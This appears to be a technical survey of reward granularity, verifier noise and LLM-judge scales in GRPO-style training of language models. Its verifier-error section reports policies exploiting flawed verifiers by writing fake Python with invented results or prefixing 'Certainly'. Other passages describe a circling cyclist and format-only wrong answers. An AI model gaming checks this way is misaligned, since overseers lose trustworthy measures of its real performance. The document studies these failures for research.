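Very easy prompts are as bad as very hard ones, because a group is as likely to tie, with every answer getting the same reward, at a pass rate of 95% as at 5%. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats pass rates from 20% to 80% as the range where GRPO reliably gets a signal. Most groups of eight tie once the pass rate drops below about 8%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

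The pass rate in the formula is for a single prompt. If a model always solves half of its training prompts and never solves the other half, its average pass rate is 50%, but every group ties.

Larger groups help with hard prompts. When the pass rate is 5%, only 4% of groups of 64 outputs tie, but the developer has to generate and grade eight times as many outputs as with groups of eight. No group size helps with a prompt that the model never solves.

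Even among groups with both passes and fails, an agent can learn more from some than from others. If four of eight outputs pass, each pass gets an advantage of +1 and each fail gets −1. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so the average advantage size falls from 1 to 0.66. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards, the size of the GRPO update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is largest when half the outputs pass.

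Finer rewards can still produce ties. Zhang and colleagues define the tie rate as the share of output pairs in a group with identical rewards, averaged over groups. In their example, a group of eight outputs has six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The six equal rewards account for 15 of the 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 54%. The group still produces an update, with advantages of +0.47 for each of the six tied outputs, −0.28 for the output with reward 0.6 and −2.56 for the output with reward 0. This update can move the policy away from the worst output, but it doesn't distinguish among the six tied outputs.

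### What a verdict can reveal

The last column of the first table measures how much an evaluator's verdict reveals, on average, to someone who already knows the pass rate:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. At a pass rate of 5%, most verdicts are fails, which carry little information because they are expected. A pass carries much more, but passes are rare, so the average is 0.29 bits per verdict. Eight verdicts together carry at most 2.3 bits about outputs that may be thousands of words long.

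A finer scale can raise this limit by giving different rewards to different kinds of failure. Suppose that 5% of outputs are correct and the rest are split equally among three kinds of failure, which earn 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Each reward then carries 1.79 bits, compared with 0.29 for a pass/fail reward, and the chance that all eight outputs tie falls from 66% to 0.03%.

The extra levels help only if the policy's outputs spread across them. A scale with a hundred levels above 0.9 adds nothing for a model whose outputs all score 0. Information in this sense also doesn't have to be useful. A random number attached to each output would break every tie and contain many bits, but none of them would be about the output's quality.

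### Why low reward variance slows learning

Rewards can also differ too little between outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the average squared distance between an output's reward and the policy's average reward on that prompt. The average weights each output by how often the policy produces it, so a reward that separates only outputs the policy almost never produces has low variance.

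Training follows the slope of the average reward, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises it fastest. If all the likely outputs earn nearly the same, shifting probability between them hardly changes the average, and the slope is nearly flat. Razin and colleagues prove that the slope also cannot steepen quickly as training proceeds. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is therefore at least a constant times

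(reward variance)^(−1/3)

For example, an evaluator might replace scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 with 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is still correct, but the variance is 2,500 times smaller, and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 14. GRPO would undo this uniform compression because it divides by the group's standard deviation, but methods that only subtract an average would not.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea with one of those methods on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five other reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. They also modified the true reward so that it kept every ranking but gave the outputs more similar scores. After they put all the rewards on the same scale, the modified reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the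 five other models.

The policy's true reward rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, one flawed model worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26. In longer runs, the gains from flawed models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, reward variance correlated with the improvement in true reward at 0.83, though across only a handful of reward functions.

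Finer rewards don't necessarily speed up learning, because making a reward finer is not the same as reducing its variance. Among all rewards between 0 and 1 with a given average, pass/fail has the highest possible variance, because every reward is either 0 or 1. Partial credit changes the average as well as the spread, so its effect depends on the pass rate. The table uses the three equally common kinds of failure described above.

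| Pass rate | Variance with pass/fail | Variance with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.153 |

By this measure, partial credit helps most where the model rarely succeeds. On the hard prompt, it separates failures that would otherwise get the same reward, whereas on the easier one it mostly narrows the gap between failures and successes.

### Adding noise to break ties

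If the problem with pass/fail rewards is that they are too often equal, a developer could make them unequal. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a small random number to each reward before computing the advantages. The number averages zero and, in one version, ranges from −0.05 to +0.05.

With this noise, GRPO reached about the same accuracy in 1,000 training steps as it otherwise did in 9,000. Final accuracy also improved on three sets of problems:

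| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K (geometry with diagrams) | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

These results come from Qwen models, which can improve even with random rewards. Wei and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K test with Llama and Mistral models and again found gains. Noise ten times as large hurt performance, and noise a fifth as large made little difference. When they replaced the discrete rewards with a reward model's continuous scores, adding noise had no visible effect.

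It is less clear why the noise works. Wei and colleagues argue that it raises the reward variance and so lowers Razin and colleagues' minimum training time. But the variance in that result measures how far apart the rewards of different outputs are. Fresh noise averages out to zero for every output, so it doesn't change the slope of the average reward. It makes each update more random, and Razin and colleagues explicitly distinguish that randomness from reward variance.

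In a tied group, this randomness can be large. Four failed outputs might receive noise of +0.03, −0.01, 0 and −0.02. Dividing by the group's tiny standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.60, −0.53, 0 and −1.07, about as large as those in a group with real differences in quality. The resulting policy updates are large but unrelated to correctness, and they cancel out only over many groups. They may help the policy explore or break a habit, but they don't reflect which failure came closest, as a finer reward can.

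### When partial credit holds a policy back

Telling the policy which failure came closest can also do harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that a mediocre output with an accurate, fairly high reward can delay a policy for an arbitrarily long time. Wrongly giving that output the lowest possible reward can get the policy to the best output sooner.

In their model, the policy has one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. It holds a number for each output, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version, where the outputs have nothing in common, training changes each logit at the rate

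probability of the output × advantage of the output

A rare output's probability therefore rises slowly even if its advantage is large. Shang and colleagues simulated a case in which the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and the rest earn −1. The starting probabilities below are illustrative, and the last two columns give each logit's initial rate of change.

| Output | Starting probability | Change with a mediocre reward of 0.8 | Change with a mediocre reward of −1 |
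|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.015 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 29% | +0.365 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 70% | −0.379 | −0.014 |

With the accurate reward of 0.8, the best output has a larger advantage than the mediocre one, 1.46 compared with 1.26. But the mediocre output is 29 times as common, so its logit rises 25 times as fast. By the time the mediocre output reaches a probability of 98%, the best output has fallen from 1% to about 0.3%. The average reward is then about 0.77, so the best output has an advantage of only 0.23, and progress almost stops because the policy hardly ever produces it.

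If the mediocre output earns −1, it becomes less likely, as do the bad ones, and only the best output becomes more likely. The policy loses some quick gains but avoids the long delay.

The theorem compares the two times as the best output's starting probability, π, shrinks. With the accurate reward, reaching the best output takes at least a constant times π^(−14/13). With the reward that puts the mediocre output at the bottom of the scale, it takes at most a constant times π^(−1). A small enough π therefore makes the accurate reward slower by any given factor. But the guaranteed ratio between the two times grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer multiplies it by only about 2.9.

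Reward variance at the start of training doesn't predict this. In the example, it is 0.69 with the accurate reward and 0.04 with the other, so the accurate reward looks better for training. But its variance collapses once almost every output is the mediocre one. A reward that separates the policy's current outputs well can therefore lead the policy to produce outputs that nearly all get the same score.

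The theorem assumes that the policy takes tiny steps along the exact gradient, which no real training run can do. Its assumption that outputs have nothing in common matters more. Shang and colleagues also show that if the mediocre and best outputs are similar, rewarding the mediocre one need not delay learning the best one. If they are extremely similar, partial credit may be necessary to reach the best output at all. If learning one works against learning the other, the delay gets worse and the policy may never reach the best output.

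On the tank problem, the solution that gives 22 has the same set-up as the correct one and goes wrong only in the division, so making that set-up more likely should also make the correct answer, 24, more likely. Rewarding neat presentation is riskier, because a neat guess has little in common with a correct solution. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses a reward that is highest for a correct answer, lower for a wrong answer in the right format, and lowest for anything else. When the problems are hard and the format is easy, the policy tends to end up giving wrong answers in the right format.

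The same analysis suggests that small reward differences among the worst outputs matter least. They rarely change where the policy ends up, because an output whose reward is below the policy's average at the start of training generally does not gain probability. Early in training on a hard task, however, the average is so low that many wrong answers are above it.

### Failed answers with positive advantages

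In GRPO, a wrong answer gets a positive advantage if its reward is above the group's average. Take a group of four failed answers with rewards of −2, −2, −2 and −1. The average is −1.75, so the first three get an advantage of −0.58 and the last gets +1.73. Pass/fail marking gave the same advantages to the three failures and the one success on the tank problem, so GRPO's normalization gives the least bad of four failures the same advantage as a lone correct answer.

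This follows from subtracting the group average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group add up to zero, so if any output gets a negative advantage, another must get a positive one. Pass/fail rewards avoid the problem because a group of only failures has equal rewards and produces no update, and in a mixed group every failure is below the average and gets a negative advantage.

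Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, observed failed outputs receiving positive advantages in practice. They trained a model to say which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −2 depending on how clearly it favoured the right one. In one output, the model favoured the wrong solution and received −1, but the average reward for the group was −1.125, so the output's advantage before scaling was +0.125. In one early batch, 18% of outputs were failures with positive advantages.

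Their remedy is a minimum for the baseline:

baseline = the larger of the group average and the lowest reward that counts as correct

With a minimum of 0, the four failures above get −2, −2, −2 and −1. The least bad failure is still penalized least, but no failure is reinforced. Once the group average rises above the minimum, correct answers are scored relative to each other, as in ordinary GRPO.

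The new baseline had little effect on performance. After training on coding problems, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 61.7% with the baseline and 60.2% without it, a gain of about two items on a test of only 157. On coding problems, accuracy was lower with the baseline, at 65.5% compared with 67.1%.

Garg and colleagues hold that training should never reinforce a failed answer when correctness is objective. But partial credit is supposed to help a model that never succeeds by reinforcing its better failures. If every failure gets a negative advantage, training discourages the answers the policy has tried without indicating what it should produce instead. Whether a positive advantage is a mistake depends on whether the better failure leads towards a correct answer, as a correct set-up with a division error does, or is merely easier to produce.

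### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a way to reward progress that cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, consider a learner that moves through a series of states, such as positions in a game or stages of a solution. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that estimates how promising each state is. For every move from a state s to the next state s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

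F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in the potential.

The guarantee holds because these rewards add each state's potential when the learner arrives and subtract it when the learner leaves. Over the whole task, only the last state's potential minus the first's remains. If every final state has zero potential, the total is −Φ(starting state) whatever the learner does. Every policy's expected reward therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

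On the tank problem, a developer might give a potential of 0 to the blank page, 0.5 to a partial solution that has found the net flow, and 0 to any finished answer. A correct solution gets +0.5 for finding the net flow, then −0.5 plus the usual reward of 1 when it finishes, for a total of 1. A solution with the slip in the division gets +0.5, then −0.5, for a total of 0. The −0.5 at the end cancels the partial credit, so each total equals the reward for the final answer alone.

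The potential does not have to be accurate for the best policy to remain the best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) tested this on a task with three states. One of the potentials it used, 10 to 20 times the size of the real reward, lowered the value of the best policy from 0.90 to −5.05, but that policy still ranked first. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training. The guarantee covers only how policies rank, so a misleading potential can still slow learning.

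Ordinary partial credit has no such guarantee, because the learner keeps it. Giving a finished answer 0.6 for a good attempt is equivalent to giving the final state a nonzero potential, which can change which policy is best when success is uncertain. Suppose a model can either write down a sound method and stop, or attempt the whole calculation, which it gets right half the time and otherwise ruins. Under pass/fail, stopping earns nothing and the attempt earns 0.5 on average. If a sound method earns 0.6 in partial credit, stopping becomes the better choice, because the attempt still averages only 0.5.

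Ng and colleagues prove that no other change to the rewards is safe in every task, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus paid at every step can favour longer attempts, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which course of action is best. In an early experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for moving towards its goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap. If the bonus had come from a potential based on the distance to the goal, with γ = 1, the cyclist would have lost as much reward moving away from the goal as it gained moving towards it.

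This safe kind of partial credit has no effect on basic GRPO, which gives each output one total reward. With γ = 1, the extra rewards add up to the same number for every output to a prompt, and subtracting the group average removes that number, so failed outputs that tied before still tie. To benefit, a developer has to credit each step separately, which makes the reward denser as well as finer.

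## Learning theory: what changes when the evaluator is noisy

Judges and reward models make mistakes, and a cut-off changes which mistakes reach the learner. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 0.6 and 0.8, and a judge scores each at its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the learner receives the scores, the weaker answer ranks higher 7.9% of the time. If the learner receives only a pass or fail, with 0.7 as the pass mark, the order reverses only when the weaker answer passes and the stronger one fails. Each has a 15.9% chance of happening, so both happen together 2.5% of the time.

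The price is a large number of ties. Pass/fail gives the two answers the same reward 26.7% of the time and ranks them correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 92.1% for fine scores. The cut-off of 0.7 is also in the best possible place for this pair, halfway between them. If the policy improves and its answers are now worth 0.8 and 1.0, both usually pass. (The table assumes that scores can go above 1.)

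| True qualities | Fine scores: correct / reversed | Pass/fail: correct / tied / reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 92.1% / 7.9% | 70.8% / 26.7% / 2.5% |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 92.1% / 7.9% | 15.8% / 84.0% / 0.1% |

### Random and systematic noise

A single reversed pair does little harm, because training averages over many outputs. For the first pair, the stronger answer passes 84% of the time and the weaker one 16%, so pass/fail favours the stronger answer on average. After accounting for how much each reward fluctuates, pass/fail needs about 15% more comparisons than fine scores to measure the difference with the same precision. For the second pair, it needs 11 times as many. Pass/fail therefore needs only slightly more comparisons than fine scores when the cut-off is well placed, but many more once the policy has improved well past it.

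Averaging works only if the noise is random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier's errors as random if their probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A verifier that flips 10% of its verdicts at random meets this definition. Errors are systematic if their probability also depends on the prompt or on other features of the output, as when a verifier passes every answer containing a certain word.

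Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove how random and systematic reward errors affect REINFORCE, a basic training method that weights each output by its reward. Random noise with an average of zero, like the noise Wei and colleagues added to break ties, leaves the average update unchanged, and its effect on individual updates shrinks in proportion to the number of outputs. A systematic error can change the average update, and using more outputs does not correct this.

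Their result also suggests that when the noise is random, a fixed grading budget is best spent on the type of grade with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. If doubling the cost of a grade cuts its variance by more than half, the better grades are worth buying. Otherwise, it is better to grade more outputs with the cheaper ones.

### How errors weaken pass/fail rewards

A false positive is a pass for a wrong output, and a false negative is a fail for a correct one. If a verifier passes 20% of wrong outputs and fails 10% of correct ones, correct outputs earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.7, whereas a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general, the gap is

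J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Subtracting the group average turns this gap into advantages. If a share s of outputs is correct, the average reward is the false positive rate plus J × s. A correct output therefore has an average advantage of J × (1 − s), and a wrong one has −J × s. With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − s and −s, so random errors multiply every average advantage by J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that this is exact only for methods that subtract an average and do no further scaling, since GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

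Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a whole GRPO training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a correct or a wrong output, and p is the probability of a wrong one. It changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is positive, p falls towards 0, and noise only slows the fall. If J is zero, p does not drift in either direction. If J is negative, wrong outputs earn more than correct ones on average, and p rises towards 1. Rad and colleagues call this switch at J = 0 a phase transition.

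In an experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
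| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of the effect matches the theory in every row. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show that they would eventually catch up, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. When 13% of outputs are correct, the formula gives learning at 52% of the noise-free speed if all the errors are false negatives, but only 23% if they are all false positives, because false positives then outnumber the correct outputs that pass. When 87% of outputs are correct, the two speeds swap. Rad and colleagues relate the difference to learning speeds late in training, but their late-stage formulas favour the verifier without false negatives, which did worse here.

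The claim that noise affects only speed depends on several assumptions:

- Errors depend only on whether an output is correct.
- The policy sometimes gets the right answer at the start.
- Training continues indefinitely in small steps, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of correct and wrong outputs, and a lower J permanently raises the share of wrong ones. The effect of noise also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors describes one in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 76% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4.

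### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Systematic false positives can ruin training even if J never becomes negative. Egashira and colleagues trained models to add and subtract long decimals, planting errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. One version passed every correct answer and also any output containing the word "python", so J was 1 minus the false positive rate and could not fall below zero. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect verifier.

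With "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. The policy put the word in front of reasoning that was mostly correct, and improving then earned it little extra reward because nearly every output already passed. Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends mainly on how common the trigger is initially and whether outputs containing it tend to be better or worse than average.

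Another version passed any answer within a certain percentage of the correct one. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the answers in most groups received the same reward and progress stalled. A finer reward that fell with the size of the error would still have separated these answers. A later version accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the final results were worse, probably because the policy learned to aim too high or too low. A verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will harm learning.

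Systematic false negatives did less harm in these experiments. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic.

### Differences too small to trust

GRPO can turn tiny differences between fine scores into large advantages, as it did with the tie-breaking noise. Pass/fail rewards limit this effect. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation of the rewards is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it never scales one group's advantages more than about 1.5 times as much as another's. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewards with fractional values have no such limit.

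Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films and other items to people who had asked for suggestions on Reddit. One possible reward for a film is the share of human replies that named it. Suppose one suggestion in a group of eight matches one of 40 replies, and the other seven match none. The matching suggestion gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the film. Li and colleagues describe this as a worst case. With controls on output length, the fractional reward trained a 2-billion-parameter model about as well as a 0/1 reward for matching any of the replies.

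*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when scores are noisy, the error in the update for a prompt grows at least in inverse proportion to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often noise flips the sign of an advantage. An output whose true quality is one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight gets a positive advantage 86% of the time if the judge's noise is as large as the real spread in quality. If the noise is three times as large, that falls to 64%.

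One remedy is to keep the fine scores but stop dividing by their standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved training with noisy continuous rewards and made little difference with error-free pass/fail rewards in mathematics.

Coarse levels can also limit the effect of very large errors. In *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, Kobayashi (2026) passes the learner's prediction errors through a series of smooth steps that flatten at the ends. An extreme error, which is probably noise, therefore hardly changes the policy. Kobayashi designed the method for simulated robots, where much of the noise comes from the learner's own predictions of future reward.

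### Equal answers with unequal scores

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that a reward model can rank every good answer above every bad one and still be a poor teacher. They measure two things:

- **Discriminative ability** is the probability that the better of two unequal answers gets the higher score.
- **Specificity** is the probability that two equally good answers get the same score. Its complement is oversensitivity.

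Both measures count score differences within a tolerance as ties. In the Wimbledon example, with a tolerance of 3 points, the reward model has a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

The theory starts with answers that are either good or bad. Bad answers score 0 plus noise and good ones score 1 plus noise, with the noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The two ranges do not overlap, so a good answer always outscores a bad one. But two good answers almost never get exactly the same score. A tolerance of ε makes more of them tie, at the cost of also tying some good answers with bad ones:

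discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε × (2 − ε)

| Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no tolerance | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, tolerance 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| Raw score, tolerance 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Pass/fail with a cut-off of 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The average for raw scores peaks at 5/6, when the tolerance is 2/3. With a cut-off halfway between the two classes, the average reaches 1, because the cut-off removes all the noise within each class while keeping the full difference between the classes.

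GRPO has no tolerance, so it acts on every difference in score. This does the most harm once the policy is good. If four equally good answers score 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, their advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With the cut-off, all four pass and get the same reward, so the policy doesn't change. In a group that mixes good and bad answers, most of the advantages come from the real difference between the two classes, so raw scores do less harm.

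When the noise follows a bell curve, the cut-off is no longer perfect. In the example that opened this section, pass/fail ranks 71% of unequal pairs correctly and ties 73% of equal ones, for an average of 72%. Raw scores with the best tolerance average 68%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the well-placed cut-off has the higher average at every noise level, though the difference shrinks to zero as the noise does.

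That average weights the two measures equally, which is questionable if the noise is random. False differences between equal answers then cancel out over many outputs, while missed differences slow learning, so discriminative ability should get more weight. The case for coarse rewards is stronger when the noise is systematic, as it is in Viswanathan and colleagues' model. There, the "noise" is a fixed property of each answer, such as its style, so a policy can learn to produce whatever scores well.

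A cut-off makes a small style preference negligible only for answers far enough from the cut-off. Suppose hedged language adds 0.05 to an answer's score in the opening example. Hedging raises the chance of passing from 97.7% to 99.4% for an answer worth 0.9, which gives the agent little incentive to hedge, but from 16% to 31% for an answer worth 0.6. With fine scores, both answers gain 0.05.

### When quality has more levels or the cut-off is unknown

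The theorem assumes only two levels of quality. Suppose instead that there are three equally common levels, worth 0, 1 and 2, with the same evenly spread noise. A single cut-off at 0.5 ties answers worth 1 with those worth 2, so it separates only two thirds of unequal pairs. Its average falls to 83%, while raw scores with the best tolerance reach 87.5%. A second cut-off at 1.5 would bring the average back to 100%. The argument therefore supports using as many reward levels as there are levels of quality.

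If quality is continuous, no two answers are exactly equal, so specificity cannot be measured. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. Their reply is plausible for a question with a short factual answer, but less so for an essay or a long proof, where small improvements can add up.

The developer also has to know where the cut-off belongs. In the two-level model with evenly spread noise, a cut-off misplaced by more than about 18% of the distance between the classes does worse on average than the best that raw scores can achieve. Reward models make placing it harder because the scores for good and bad answers may shift from prompt to prompt. Passing every answer above the median for its prompt is simple, but it fails about half the answers even when all are good. For the reward model in the Wimbledon example, this rule raised specificity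 from 42% to 60% on a benchmark with many equally good answers, but cut discriminative ability from 99% to 68%.

Viswanathan and colleagues instead estimate how uncertain each score is. They score an answer four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units, and give the same reward to answers whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount. The number of reward levels can vary from prompt to prompt. On the same benchmark, specificity rose to 53% and discriminative ability fell only to 97%.

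This method can merge scores that the reward model is unsure about, but it cannot detect a consistent mistake. For the Wimbledon model, the set amount was 10 points, so Djokovic and Farah, who are 18 points apart, would still get different rewards. Farah could also end up in the same group as Jack Sock, who won nothing.

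## Measurements of judges: how reliably they use different scales

Changing the scale can change a real judge's judgment, whereas in these models of noise a coarser scale only changes how the score is reported. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same 2,284 answers on thirteen scales, kept the rest of the prompt the same, and rescaled every score to 0–100. On average across the other twelve scales, 14% of scores were more than 10 points away from the score the same answer got on a 0–5 scale. Rounding to a whole number on the 0–5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so rounding alone cannot explain these changes.

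The number of levels made little difference. On scales of 0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1,000, the share was always about 10%. It rose to 24% on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, and was far higher on some other scales with unusual limits, because judges favour round numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0. Judges probably meant this as full marks, but it is only 80% of the way up the scale.

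Kim and colleagues then told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On competition mathematics, this instruction cut the share of large changes on the 6.2–7.2 scale from 65% to 3%. On open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

### Agreement with people

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. It is 1 if all raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently harsher than another.

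In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six language models to rate 150 items on three scales. The items came from six benchmarks, whose tasks included judging summaries, toxic language and the similarity of two sentences. The first column of figures compares the students' average rating with the models' average rating.

| Scale | Students and models (ICC) | Among students (ICC) | Among models (ICC) |
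|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, but the differences were small. With 150 items, sampling error alone could put the figure for 0–5 anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.89, although comparisons between scales are more precise because they use the same items. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, but each of these results is based on only 25 items.

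The weak result for 0–10 may be due more to the students than to the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while it hardly changed among the six women.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested twelve combinations of prompt and scale with ten newer models. The models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others. For comparison, 10 people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set and 15 had rated each one in the toxicity set, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the models' average error per sentence, converted to points on that scale.

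| Scale | Error for sentiment | Error for toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Toxicity ratings were much worse on a scale from −3 to 3 than on one from 1 to 7, although both have seven levels. Ratings on the −3 to 3 scale were too high by 0.31 points on average, probably because models took 0 to mean "neutral" when it was halfway to the most toxic rating. For the same model and prompt, changing the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Prompts that explained each level reduced the problem.

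Li and colleagues found 0–5 slightly better than 0–100, which seems to conflict with these results. But they allowed fractions on every scale, so that a model could answer 3.7 out of 5, which means they compared ranges of numbers rather than numbers of levels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked for whole numbers on the 1–7 scale and compared the answers with people's average ratings, such as 4.6, which a whole number cannot match exactly.

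The finer scales had lower error mostly because they involve less rounding, and the models' judgments themselves were not much better. If the models' errors on 0–100 follow a bell curve, rounding to whole numbers on 1–7 would raise the error from 0.33 to about 0.40 for sentiment and from 0.54 to about 0.59 for toxicity. The observed errors on 1–7 were only slightly higher, at 0.41 and 0.61.

An older study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), found yet another ranking of the scales when GPT-4 rated summaries of news articles. GPT-4's average correlation with expert ratings was 0.34 on a 1–5 scale, 0.43 on 1–10 and 0.38 on 1–100. This evidence makes it hard to recommend one range for every judge and task.

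### How many levels judges use

Judges leave most of a fine scale unused. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three models graded 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. On a 0–100 scale, each model used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and 75% to nearly 100% of its scores were multiples of five.

Even those counts exaggerate how fine the scores are, because some scores are much more common than others. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels, which is 1 divided by the chance that two random responses get the same score. If that chance is 10%, the effective number is ten, the same as for a scale with ten equally common levels.

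| Scale | Scores used | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 33–37 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

In practice, a 0–100 scale is therefore two to three times as fine as a 1–5 scale, not twenty times. The extra levels still carried some information. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the top-scored response matched GPT-4's top choice 51% of the time with accept/reject, 58% with 1–5 and 61% with 0–100. Random picks would have matched 36% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people.

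Some measures of agreement understate the information lost when a judge ties responses. Suppose the correct order of three responses is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. One common version of Kendall's rank correlation gives this judge 0.82, because it adjusts for the tie. Another gives 0.67, because it counts the tie as a missed comparison. Accept/reject was the best format for two of the three judges on the first measure, but worse than both numerical scales for all three on the second.

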